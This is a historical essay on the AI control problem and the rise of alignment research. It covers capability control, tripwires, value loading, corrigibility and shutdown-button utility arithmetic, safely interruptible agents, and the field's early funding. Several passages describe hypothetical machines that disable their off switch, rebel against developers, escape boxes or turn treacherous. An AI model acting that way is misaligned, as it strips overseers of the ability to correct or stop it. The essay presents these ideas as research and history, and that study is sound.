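The economist Robin Hanson put much more faith in this approach. According to the LessWrong reading group's notes in *Superintelligence 13*, he argued that it matters more for AIs to share our institutions, and use them to keep the peace among themselves, than to have the right values. He thought people trust their neighbours because of shared institutions, rather than because they are sure their neighbours share their values. His argument is strongest if takeoff is slow and no machine gets far ahead.

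Developers could also reward the machine themselves. Bostrom imagined a machine whose final goal was to collect secret number sequences called reward tokens. Its developers would generate the tokens in advance and could destroy them. The first token would provide 99% of the utility the machine could ever have, the second 99% of the remainder, and so on.

Suppose that losing one token means losing all the later ones too. If cooperating carries a 1% risk of this at each step, a cooperative machine can expect about 0.99 of its maximum utility. If rebelling carries a 2% risk, even a rebellion that secured every later token would be worth at most 0.98, so the machine cooperates. A machine that valued all tokens equally might not, because a long enough supply of future tokens could make up for the extra risk.

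The machine might also doubt that people would keep rewarding it, since they could change their minds or fall ill. If it considered losing the rewards more likely than a failed rebellion, it would rebel. The developers would also need to know whether the machine's work was good for them before they rewarded it. The scheme works only if they have already given the machine a final goal of collecting tokens, so it depends on motivation selection.

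Bostrom discussed an odd way that incentives might restrain even a machine able to take over the world. If the machine had a modest goal, such as obtaining a few tokens, it might obey because it suspected that it was living in a computer simulation whose operators rewarded obedience. This suspicion would have little effect on a machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible, because it could make so few in a simulation that it might as well act as though its world were real.

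Stunting means giving the machine slow hardware, little memory or little information. Developers would have to stunt it enough to keep it from finding a way to make itself more intelligent, but not so much that it is just ordinary software. Restricting its information to a narrow subject is less safe than it sounds, because a superintelligence that had only seen data on peptide chemistry might still work out a good deal about the instruments that produced the data and the society that built them. A heavily stunted machine would also do nothing to prevent an intelligence explosion in someone else's laboratory.

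Tripwires are automatic tests that shut the system down when they detect signs of danger. They can monitor its behavior, rate of improvement or internal workings, and they work even if the system doesn't know about them. Bostrom recommended using them during development, together with planted temptations that would expose a faulty system, but he doubted that tripwires could contain a full superintelligence. IEET reports that he also worried that developers would grow impatient and weaken tripwires that kept halting their project.

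People can also monitor a machine's plans only if they can read them. Bostrom noted that some neural networks are opaque and suggested that this might be a reason to avoid them, but developers went on to build AI systems with opaque networks.

### Choosing what it wants

The most obvious form of motivation selection is direct specification, in which programmers write the right values or rules into the machine. The best-known example is Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), Danaher points out that people come to harm all the time, so a superintelligent robot might put everyone into a coma to keep them safe. The programmers could define harm more carefully, but then they would have to define the words in the definition. Danaher adds that every moral rule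 we know of has counterexamples. For instance, a rule to save as many lives as possible seems to permit killing one person to give their organs to five others.

Katja Grace, who led the reading group, wasn't convinced that such examples proved much. In *Superintelligence 14* she noted that they show only that a few people, thinking part-time, have not produced a watertight specification. A thousand researchers working for a decade might do far better. Pessimists reply that values are fragile, like a phone number, where one wrong digit makes the rest useless. People disagree about how fragile values are, and nobody had tried the larger research effort Grace described.

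Domesticity means giving the machine a goal that keeps it to a small task in a narrow setting. Bostrom thought it might be easier to specify how a superintelligence should behave in one situation than in every possible situation. Domesticity combines well with boxing, because a domesticated machine wouldn't try to escape. Bostrom's optimism surprised one member of the reading group, because he had earlier argued that even making a fixed number of paperclips could be a dangerous goal. Domesticity works only if the machine's definition of a small impact matches ours, so it still requires specifying a concept precisely, which it was meant to avoid.

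Indirect normativity means giving the machine a procedure for working out what it should value, rather than a list of values. Bostrom argued that our present understanding of what we want, or of what is right, is probably deeply flawed. A superintelligence would be better than we are at thinking about these questions, so he proposed leaving some of that thinking to the machine.

The main example was coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004. The machine would try to do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", as Burden quotes him. "Extrapolated" means that our wishes are improved in this way. For example, if some people wanted to ban a medicine because they falsely believed it was poisonous, the machine would consider what they would want if they knew the truth. "Coherent" means that the machine would act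 where the improved wishes agreed.

Not all disagreements come from mistakes. One reader in the group gave the example of people who want as many children as possible and people who want to preserve a pristine environment. Both sides could have their facts right, and no amount of extra knowledge is sure to reconcile them. Burden notes that Yudkowsky left open how much agreement is enough and intended the idea more as a design philosophy than a blueprint.

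A mistake in the procedure could be as disastrous as a mistake in a list of values. Programmers would still need a way to make the machine adopt whatever values the procedure produced.

The last method, augmentation, starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human's, and makes it more intelligent. Developers can use it only if they create superintelligence by enhancing something like a brain, not if they write an AI from scratch. It might also magnify hidden flaws or create new ones. Danaher suggests that even a kind person, made superintelligent, might conclude that humanity should cease to exist.

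According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thought the question was which set of methods would suit a given situation. He didn't choose one of the eight as the best.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The control problem depends partly on what kind of system people build, and Bostrom distinguished four kinds. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines them briefly. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. A tool is a more flexible and capable version of ordinary software and isn't much like an agent.

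For example, an oracle would tell us how to get rid of malaria if we asked. A genie would get rid of it on command and then wait for further orders. A sovereign whose goal was to improve human health might decide by itself to start with malaria and then go on to the next disease. A tool would help scientists with particular jobs, such as predicting how a drug binds to a protein, without having any goal of its own.

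An oracle is the easiest of these to box, and it is the standard example of domesticity. But an oracle whose goal is to answer correctly has a reason to acquire more computers. *Superintelligence 15* includes a warning that people predict other minds by using their own, which makes answering questions feel like a separate ability that needs no optimisation. The machine still has to search for its answers, and how it searches affects what it does.

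Bostrom had a similar worry about tools. A program with no goals can still find dangerous plans if it searches widely enough for anything that scores well. He described an experiment in which a search process had to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. To the researchers' surprise, it instead produced a makeshift radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. People could inspect a circuit like that before using it, which is an advantage of tools over sovereigns, but this advantage shrinks as the designs become harder to understand.

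### Why research turned to values

Bostrom didn't think people could restrain a superintelligence forever, so he treated capability control as temporary. It could protect developers while they worked out how to give the machine acceptable values, a problem he called value loading. They couldn't list every possible state of the world and assign a number to each, because there are far too many states. They would have to find some general way for the machine to acquire the values.

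Grace gave another reason in *Superintelligence 13*. Someone who keeps a superintelligence safely in a box can't use its full capacity, and sooner or later a less careful developer will build one without a box. She compared capability control to slowing down AI research, which delays the problem without solving it. She also thought this view might be too pessimistic. A restrained machine might be almost as useful as a friendly one if people knew how to work with it, or it might at least help them reach a safer position. Paul Christiano had already outlined ways to get useful work out of an untrusted machine.

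MIRI's first technical research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, focused on an AI's values and goals rather than on boxes and tripwires. It divided the work into three parts: how to design an agent that reliably pursues its goal, how to make the agent tolerate its designers' mistakes, and how to specify the goal.

Most of the first part was mathematics. One problem, logical uncertainty, is how an agent should assign probabilities to statements that follow from what it already knows but that it hasn't had time to work out. Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi may reasonably put the chance that it is a 7 at 10%, but standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner has already drawn every logical conclusion. Another problem, Vingean reflection, is how an agent can justifiably trust a successor more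 intelligent than itself when it can't predict what the successor will do. This matters if a machine is going to keep the same goal while redesigning itself many times.

Both problems come from the picture of a self-improving agent that reasons explicitly about its goals. They are also connected to indirect normativity. *Superintelligence 14* discusses which questions people must settle before leaving the rest to an AI, such as how it should make decisions and what it should believe before it has evidence. Grace notes that MIRI's technical work often concerns such questions. The agenda gave mathematicians something definite to work on without an AGI to test, but it offered much less to people training neural networks.

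### The shutdown button

The agenda's second part, tolerance of mistakes, led to the best-known result of this period. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong introduced the term "corrigibility" in a 2015 paper of that name. A corrigible system lets its makers correct it or shut it down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the four also wanted such a system to avoid deceiving people, to preserve safety measures and to repair any that break.

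A shutdown button shows why the control problem is hard. Suppose a machine assigns a utility of 10 to continuing to work and 0 to being shut down, and thinks there is a 30% chance that someone will press the button. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Disabling it has an expected utility of 10, so the machine has a reason to disable it.

The designers might respond by making shutdown worth 20. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13, but ensuring it gets pressed is worth 20. The machine has a reason to press the button itself, or to behave so alarmingly that somebody else does.

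The designers could also compensate the machine exactly, so that shutdown is worth 10 too. Armstrong had proposed this method, called utility indifference, in 2010. The machine gets 10 either way, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a shutdown. But it also has no reason to keep the button working. If repairing a broken wire lowers the machine's utility by 1, it gets 9 by repairing the wire and 10 by ignoring it. If it builds another machine to help with its work, it has no reason to give that one a button.

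*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports that Soares and his co-authors proved that none of the designs they considered met one of their five criteria, and concluded that the problem remained "wide open". Burden describes how exact compensation can also encourage gambling. Suppose a risky plan has an even chance of yielding 18 or 0. Its average is 9, so the machine would normally prefer a certain 10. But if people press the button whenever the plan fails, the machine gets 10 instead of 0. The plan is then worth 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 10 = 14, so the machine takes the risk.

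How the compensation is calculated also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a version that compensates the machine for shutting down with the reward it would expect once it had reached the point where someone might press the button. Suppose it would expect a reward of 6 from there, but 10 if it took a route that avoided the button. Compensation of 6 would still leave it a reason to take the other route. The paper suggests basing the compensation on what the machine would have expected if it had avoided shutdown.

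*Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference produces a weak form of obedience under certain conditions, including that people stay vigilant and remain able to shut down both the machine and anything it builds. The designers would then have to find other ways to guarantee much of what they had wanted the machine to preserve.

By then, according to *Absolutist AI* (2023), research on corrigibility had reached "something of an impasse". That paper proposes a machine that prefers to stay on but recognises a duty to leave the shutdown button alone and a duty to shut down when it is pressed. This design requires no balancing of utilities, but its designers would have to state the duties without loopholes and train the machine to follow them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* questions whether a machine should always avoid causing its own shutdown, since people might well want it to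 request shutdown if its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. Another line of research, the off-switch game, makes the machine unsure of its goal so that it has a reason to defer to people.

Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind took up a narrower problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They asked whether repeatedly interrupting machines that learn from rewards would distort what they learn. In one of their examples, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or get a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person has to stop the robot and carry it in. The robot may learn to expect less reward from going outside and stay indoors even when the weather is fine.

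Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Suppose that once the robot is outside, its best next action is worth 10 and a forced return is worth 0, and that people force it back half the time. A method called Sarsa learns from the actions that actually follow, so its estimate for going outside is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If sorting boxes is worth 6, the robot stays in. Q-learning, another common method, uses the value of the best next action even when the robot is forced back. Its estimate for going outside is 10, so the robot goes out.

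Orseau and Armstrong defined an agent as safely interruptible if, in the long run, interruptions don't stop it from learning the behaviour that would be best without them. They proved that Q-learning already has this property under suitable conditions, and that Sarsa has it after a small change. They also proved that even an idealised agent with unlimited computing power can be made safely interruptible in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate.

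These were proofs about algorithms that people used, which was unusual in this literature. But they concern what an agent learns after enough exploration, and a dangerous machine might do harm long before then. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* places the method among the "indifference" techniques, and it has a similar limitation. An agent that ignores interruptions when it values its actions has no reason to resist the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working.

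### Whether there would be a second try

Bostrom argued that a solution must be ready before the first superintelligence because people would get only one chance. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes a later version of this claim, as described in a review by former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler. Engineers who lose a spacecraft can try again after a few years for hundreds of millions of dollars, but according to the book, everyone may die if people lose control of a superintelligence.

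Several early readers doubted that a superintelligence would be hard to control. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the science writer Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to ways of pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, called control an engineering problem. He said AIs had not yet made a decision their creators regretted, and that if they did, people would change the algorithms, as they always had. A member of the reading group thought people could stop even a runaway superintelligence by switching off every computer and network for days, but expected millions of deaths as a result.

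The record Kelly cites comes from machines that couldn't resist, so it is weak evidence about machines that can. Clegg's power station is no help if the machine behaves well until it no longer depends on that station. But both replies are good if the machine is only somewhat more capable than people, or if it reveals its goals too early. The claim that there is only one chance applies to the first machine that can stop people from replacing it, which may not be the first dangerous machine or even the first superintelligence. Developers may get many tries before that machine is built. How much those tries teach them depends on whether weaker machines fail in the same ways as stronger ones. Bostrom's treacherous turn argument gives reason to fear, but doesn't prove, that they won't.

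Even if Bostrom was right, developers wouldn't need a complete account of human values in advance if they could build a machine that reliably let them correct it. Corrigibility looked so valuable because it would give them a second try, but they would still have to get corrigibility itself right the first time.

Developers would also have to use any solution to the control problem. A political scientist in the reading group objected that the other members kept writing "we", as though everyone who built AI would be equally careful. In practice, rival states and agencies keep secrets from one another and compete for money and prestige. A sponsor afraid of losing a race may tell developers to leave out a safeguard that slows the machine down, or reward them for finishing before they have tested it. This failure would fall under the ordinary problem between sponsors and developers, which Bostrom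 thought needed no new methods.

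## How "Friendly AI" and "the control problem" became "alignment"

Most researchers who took up Bostrom's control problem soon began calling it "alignment" instead. MIRI adopted the term in late 2014, as did Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook. MIRI and Russell meant different things by it, and Paul Christiano later gave it a third meaning. As a result, two people can agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is aligned.

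### The names before 2014

The term "Friendly AI" came first. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) told a mailing list that he had set out the previous September to write a small subpaper on the subject, which had grown to more than twice the length of the rest of the paper it came from.

Yudkowsky defined "Friendly AI" by what a system does, although the name suggests a machine with a pleasant character. He wrote that the term implied only "a set of external behaviors that a human would roughly call 'friendly'", not a particular internal design such as a copy of human friendship instincts. As an example, he imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. A Friendly AI in charge of traffic there would send cars to whichever side led to fewer accidents.

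*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction, gives a similar definition but adds "nice rather than hostile", which sounds more like a temperament. A reader could easily conclude that the whole problem was to make the machine kind.

The phrase "value alignment" is almost as old. Shapiro and Shachter used it in *User-agent value alignment* (2002), a paper for AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* symposium. They started from the principal-agent problem, as Bostrom did twelve years later. Their principal is a user, and their agent is a device that can perceive and do only a few things, so the two don't see a task in the same terms. They identified the conditions the user needs to trust the device and proved that these can always be created. The paper had only 18 citations by one much later count, and nobody has shown that Russell took the phrase from it.

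### Autumn 2014

In *The Myth Of AI*, a talk published on the website Edge on 14 November 2014, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that stories about machines taking over distract people from real harms, such as the failure to pay the translators whose work makes automatic translation possible. Edge's editor invited replies and mentioned Bostrom's new book as one reason people were discussing the subject again.

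Russell replied that month. He was worried about machines that make excellent decisions in pursuit of a badly chosen utility function, not about machines becoming conscious or malicious. He compared the result to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. If a function leaves out something people care about, he wrote, the machine will often push that thing to an extreme.

For example, suppose a machine divides 100 units of water between a wheat farm and a village. Its utility function includes only the harvest, which equals the square root of the farm's share. The harvest is 9.95 if the farm gets 99 units and 10 if it gets all 100, so the machine takes the village's last unit of water for a gain of 0.05. If the function also included the square root of the village's share, the machine would split the water evenly.

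Russell wanted the field to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He added, in a passage that Bostrom's institute, FHI, quoted, that researchers would have to solve "the value alignment problem" even for fairly unintelligent systems that work around people. This made value alignment a problem for ordinary AI researchers, including those who didn't expect to see a superintelligence. The Cambridge existential risk centre, CSER, publicised the essay in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014).

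MIRI changed its vocabulary within the same few weeks. According to Rob Bensinger of MIRI, drafts of its research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. MIRI released the agenda on 23 December and announced it in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

Bensinger later recalled that MIRI and Russell were both looking for a new name because the field was becoming established, and that both disliked "the control problem". By his account, Russell suggested "the alignment problem" in conversation, and MIRI liked it. MIRI dropped the word "value" because it didn't want people to think that teaching a machine values was the whole job. "Friendly" had given that impression too, and MIRI wanted something more neutral.

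Yudkowsky gave a related reason in an online explainer begun in 2015. He thought "control problem" sounded adversarial, as though a rocket were already pointing the wrong way and its builders had to wrestle with it. He also disliked "AI safety", because engineers don't have a separate theory of "bridge safety" for keeping bridges up. He saw pointing the machine in the right direction as part of building it.

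The new word may also have had commercial advantages. A forum reader who saw Russell's essay that November noted that a firm whose trading program rewrites itself would want proof that the new version still aims to make money. Such a firm might pay for research on aligning goals, even if it had no interest in the fate of humanity.

The dates fit Bensinger's story, but they don't establish who thought of the word. Before the switch, MIRI's drafts had described a system as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers." Russell later said, when asked at an event, that he hadn't coined the name of the problem.

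### How the word spread

Christiano was slower to adopt the term. In 2016 he still preferred "AI control" for the problem of making sure AI systems don't competently pursue the wrong thing, and he wrote a blog with that name. In 2017 Bensinger suggested in an email discussion that he use "AI alignment" for the principal-agent problem between developers and their machine. Christiano took this to mean that a machine is aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants. He later said he had probably misunderstood Bensinger.

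By 2018 Christiano had renamed his blog AI Alignment. That April he published his definition, and the AI researcher Rohin Shah started a newsletter about alignment research. The Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, opened in July. In April 2020 Wikipedia's editors replaced "motivation control" with "alignment", and in October Brian Christian published *The Alignment Problem*, a book for general readers. OpenAI eventually had an alignment team.

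Russell, who had done much to bring the word "alignment" into use, used it less and less consistently. He wrote about "robustly beneficial" and then "provably beneficial" AI, and the subtitle of his 2019 book refers to "the problem of control". So although he may have suggested the word, most people who use it today probably got it, directly or indirectly, from MIRI.

### Whose values, and how much else

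Russell wrote about the values of the human race, but many people who repeated his phrase meant something narrower. *The Value Alignment Problems Problem* (2017), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, reports that AI researchers, when pressed, usually said "the user's values". The post notes that economists would call these preferences. A machine aligned with one user's preferences could help him cheat his neighbours, which a machine aligned with humanity's values presumably wouldn't do.

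A Berkeley dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, treats value alignment as a problem between a system and the principal or principals it acts for. A Stanford course in 2026 still treated what a system should be aligned with as an open question. In *Value Alignment*, Hu (2026) told students that doing what we really want could mean doing what we intend, what we prefer or what is in our best interest. He added a fourth possibility, doing what is morally right, because the first three consider only the user.

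MIRI's answer also changed. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". A footnote in another version, *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, suggested that "the interests of sentient beings" might be more careful wording, since people shouldn't benefit at the expense of animals or sentient machines. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in the agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked how to align systems with "the interests of the operators".

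Bensinger explains this as a lowering of ambitions. As deep learning advanced, MIRI came to think that nobody would have time to work out humanity's extrapolated wishes before someone built a dangerous machine. It wanted researchers to learn how to make a powerful AI do one difficult, limited task safely, ideally a task that would stop others from destroying the world. Its test case was to produce two strawberries identical at the cellular level without causing anything strange or disruptive. This task raises few moral questions, but a superintelligence could still do terrible damage while carrying it out.

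According to Bensinger, MIRI used "alignment" to mean any technical way of getting good results from powerful AI, including confining it or limiting its capabilities, while Russell used it to mean giving the machine good goals that make it defer to people. Bensinger thought Christiano's narrower meaning came partly from this difference.

MIRI's texts support only part of this account. By January 2017 at the latest, Yudkowsky's explainer defined alignment as developing advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes, which is as broad as Bensinger says. The two research agendas also cover much more than values. Taylor and colleagues wanted to find ways to keep a machine from doing harm even when its goal is slightly wrong, such as by making it stop once it has done a job well enough.

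But boxing isn't a research topic in either agenda, and Yudkowsky had warned designers in 2001 not to count on restraining a machine. Christiano pointed out that nearly all of MIRI's work would count as alignment under his narrower definition. Soares looked over Bensinger's longer account and said it didn't "quite line up with my recollections", though he thought it might be better than nothing.

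### A well-meaning assistant who gets it wrong

Suppose a man with a meeting in Sydney, Nova Scotia, asks an AI assistant to book him a flight to Sydney. The assistant is only trying to get him where he wants to go, but it buys a non-refundable ticket to Australia.

This assistant is aligned by Christiano's definition. He calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The assistant is trying to do what the man wants, even though he doesn't want to be flown to Australia. If it knew him better, it would make fewer mistakes but wouldn't be more aligned. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment".

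He drew the line there because he thought a capable machine working against people was the more urgent danger, and that preventing it would take different methods from correcting a helpful machine's mistakes. He argued that if alignment means good outcomes, nearly everyone in AI could claim to be working on it, including people who only make systems more capable.

Bensinger defended the broad meaning, arguing that good outcomes are what everyone actually wants. With a narrower definition, he said, researchers might pursue a target that turned out not to matter, or neglect a useful safeguard just because it didn't fit.

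Other researchers thought Christiano's line was hard to draw. A machine that learns what people want by watching them may start from a false theory of how people behave and arrive at a completely wrong goal. Suppose the assistant sees the man take the bus every day and concludes that he loves buses, when he can't afford a taxi. If it then fills his holidays with bus trips, it isn't obvious whether it is trying to help him and failing or pursuing a goal of its own. With a powerful enough machine, a mistake of this kind could be catastrophic. Defenders of the definition agreed that this was possible but thought it less likely than a machine knowingly pursuing something other than what people want.

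Russell's version gives a less definite answer. In another essay for Edge, he wrote that being "better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions", because a machine can predict the world perfectly and still have the wrong utility function. If the assistant knew which Sydney the man meant but mixed up the airport codes, it had the right goal but was wrong about a fact. If it had learned the wrong thing about what he wanted, the mistake was in its values.

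Russell also hoped that machines would start with a very wide range of guesses about what people want and would avoid risks, so that they would ask before doing anything serious. An assistant designed this way would have checked before it paid. To do so, it would have to realise how little it knows, as well as want to help.

The assistant is not aligned in MIRI's broad sense, because the man ends up on the wrong continent. Requiring him to approve every payment would make it more aligned in this sense, but not in Christiano's. As for the older terms, the booking isn't Friendly behaviour, because it harms the man, and it hardly raises Bostrom's control problem, because he can stop using the assistant whenever he likes.

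The man can't tell from any of these labels whether he should keep the assistant. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) separates an agent's values from its accuracy and its reach, meaning the actions available to it. Suppose the man finds the best flight 60% of the time and his well-meaning assistant finds it 50%. A rival assistant identifies the best flight 90% of the time, but in one case out of five it books a worse one to earn a commission. The man gets the best flight 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time with the rival, so he should choose it even though it is less aligned.

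This works only because the worst the rival can do is book a bad flight. The paper finds that delegating problems of any kind to an agent requires near-perfect alignment of values and complete trust in its accuracy. Bostrom's case is much closer to this unrestricted delegation, because he worried about a machine whose reach nobody could limit.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* uses different terms again. It defines a problem of "control" as an agent's failure to act as its principal prefers, whether because its preferences differ or because its ability is poor. By that definition, the well-meaning assistant's failure is a control problem but not an alignment problem.

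One critic of the broad definition found it absurd to call a machine aligned if it wants to hurt people but its makers' precautions prevent it. Bensinger replied that people call Russia and China aligned without assuming that either cares about the other as much as it cares about itself. From 2023, researchers also used "AI control", the name Christiano had given up, for safeguards meant to work even if a model is misaligned.

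## The conferences, money and online communities that built the field

When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July 2014, people who wanted to work on the control problem had very few places to apply, mainly MIRI and Bostrom's institute, FHI. By the end of 2016, Elon Musk had paid for a worldwide grant programme, and a foundation backed by one of Facebook's founders had decided to spend heavily on AI risk.

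### The book's reception

The University of Oxford's *AI*, an impact statement from 2021, reported that *Superintelligence* had sold over 250,000 copies and been translated into 31 languages. Most of the figures on the book's success come from this statement, in which Oxford was arguing for its own impact. British universities submit such statements to a national assessment that helps decide how much public research money they get.

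Oxford also claimed that the book had reached more than seven million people. This looks like the number of plays of Bostrom's TED talk by October 2020, about 4.8 million on TED's site and 2.2 million on YouTube. Some viewers will have watched more than once, and many will not have read the book.

Bill Gates and Musk both endorsed the book. Oxford quoted an August 2014 post in which Musk said the book was worth reading and "We need to be super careful with AI." It left out the end of the post, where he called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

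Reviewers disagreed about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *The Economist* wrote in August 2014 that the arrival of a second intelligent species would matter enough to deserve hard thinking now, even if it seemed remote. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence* (2015) that Bostrom overestimated both how much power a machine would get from being intelligent and how hard it would be to give it decent ethics. Davis suggested picking some admirable people who have died and telling the machine not to do anything that most of them would have seriously objected to.

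That is a better rule than most of those Bostrom argued against, because it relies on the machine's knowledge of people instead of a programmer's definitions. But it only helps if the machine's goals lead it to follow the rule, and Bostrom had argued that they might not.

Oxford also collected comments from ordinary readers, one of whom wrote that the book "Makes me want to change fields and work on the control problem". For many people to do that, someone had to fund the work, and established AI researchers had to stop treating the subject as science fiction.

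### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and several others founded in 2014, set out to win over those researchers. It held a private conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, with money from Jaan Tallinn, who had been one of the Singularity Institute's main donors. The programme is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The organisers admitted no journalists and did not allow anyone to repeat a speaker's remarks without permission.

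The scientific committee included Russell, all three founders of DeepMind, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and Russell's co-author on the textbook. The nearly 80 people in the group photograph include Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hanson, and Ilya Sutskever, a deep learning researcher who helped found OpenAI later that year. Armstrong and Orseau, who published their work on interruptible agents in 2016, were also there.

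One session of about three hours, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", dealt with superintelligence. Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman gave the talks, and Yudkowsky and Vinge sat on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. The rest of the programme covered jobs, how and when somebody might build human-level AI, and questions such as who should pay when a driverless car kills someone, so even AI researchers who thought Yudkowsky was a crank had good reasons to come.

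The institute published an open letter shortly afterwards, with a longer document on research priorities. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Russell, Tegmark and Bostrom's FHI colleague Daniel Dewey wrote the first drafts. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and stated that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Unlike Bostrom's book, it mentioned neither superintelligence nor extinction.

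The priorities document split the technical work into four parts. Verification means checking that engineers built a system correctly, and validity means checking that they built the right system. Security means keeping out people who want to tamper with the system, and control means being able to fix it once it is running. A vacuum cleaner that meets its specification but sucks up a pet hamster has a validity problem, and if it has no off switch, it also has a control problem. The document discussed an intelligence explosion in a part about the long term, after sections on labour markets and law.

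CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, presented the letter to the public in the same mild tone. It discussed weapons, liability and the 2010 stock market crash, in which trading algorithms played a part. It reassured readers that human-level AI was "still decades away, or possibly even centuries". CRASSH said only that people couldn't assume they would get it right by default, whereas Bostrom had called human extinction a plausible default outcome.

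More than 5,000 people, including researchers from Google DeepMind and Facebook, had signed the letter by the time FHI wrote about it. The wording made this possible, because practically anyone can agree that machines should do what we want. For the same reason, the signatures are limited evidence of support for Bostrom's argument. Someone could sign while rejecting all of his premises, and many signatories probably did.

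Still, the letter made work on the subject respectable. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), a survey of how AI researchers have tried to influence their own field, calls the conference a "landmark event". A second conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017 led to a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed.

Musk gave the institute $10 million within two weeks of the conference. Galef (2015) wrote in *January 2015 Newsletter* that grant applications would open on 22 January, and that economists, lawyers and ethicists could apply as well as AI researchers. In July the institute announced the first awards, about $7 million for 37 projects chosen from nearly 300 applications. Open Philanthropy had added about $1.2 million to Musk's money.

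The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a centre on AI policy run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge. MIRI received $250,000 for its work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned. Other grants paid for research on how AI systems could explain their decisions, on keeping autonomous weapons under human control, and on the economic effects of automation. The first round, like the letter, was only partly about the problem in Bostrom's book. A second round of about $2 million in 2018 was specifically for AGI safety.

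### Open Philanthropy changes its mind

Musk's single gift was large for the time, but Open Philanthropy became a much steadier source of money. Its decision depended unusually heavily on one man, Holden Karnofsky. He had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar, and Open Philanthropy grew out of it. Most of the money Open Philanthropy spends comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The foundation deliberately gives great weight to the judgement of individual staff members.

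For years Karnofsky was a sceptic. In a 2012 post on LessWrong, he explained why GiveWell wouldn't recommend donating to the Singularity Institute. One of his main objections was that the institute had neglected the option of building tools rather than agents. Google Maps works out the best route but doesn't drive the car, and he thought a very intelligent machine could work the same way.

In a September 2016 post, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained what had changed. He wrote that he had first come across the idea of AI risk in 2007 and was bothered most that hardly anyone with relevant expertise seemed worried. He guessed that the experts had good reasons not to worry but didn't think it worth arguing with amateurs. The tool–agent distinction seemed like a strong candidate for such a reason.

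Then Karnofsky got to know AI researchers, saw how they and others received *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from the Puerto Rico conference. Howie Lempel, who was working on Open Philanthropy's investigation of global catastrophic risks, had attended it, according to the biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). Karnofsky came to believe that the experts had no secret rebuttal. No academic field was responsible for the question, because it mixed technical and social problems and didn't belong to any one branch of computer science.

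This is a good reason not to count experts' silence as evidence against the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is real. If nobody has the relevant expertise, nobody can confirm Bostrom's argument either, and donors have to assess it themselves.

Karnofsky used to distrust projects where you can't try something, see how it goes and adjust. Reading about the history of philanthropy persuaded him that donors had often achieved a lot by reasoning alone, even allowing for people's tendency to write mostly about the successes. He had also stopped avoiding simple, logical arguments that have no obvious flaws but lead to uncomfortable conclusions, and started to take them seriously. He added that he wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind.

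In an impact statement, the University of Oxford put Open Philanthropy's total commitments on risks from advanced AI at $114,813,767 from 2015 to 2020, or about $20 million a year. Oxford credited this partly to Bostrom, with some grounds. Open Philanthropy had recommended *Superintelligence* in an August 2015 report, and one of its programme officers wrote in an email for the statement that Bostrom's work had directly influenced its decisions. But Open Philanthropy was also a major funder of FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, so the officer's account is not independent evidence.

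Oxford also claimed that Karnofsky had named the book as one of the reasons he was convinced. In his post, Karnofsky credits the book's reception. A good reception doesn't show that the book's argument is right, and Karnofsky had known the argument since 2007.

### The founding of OpenAI

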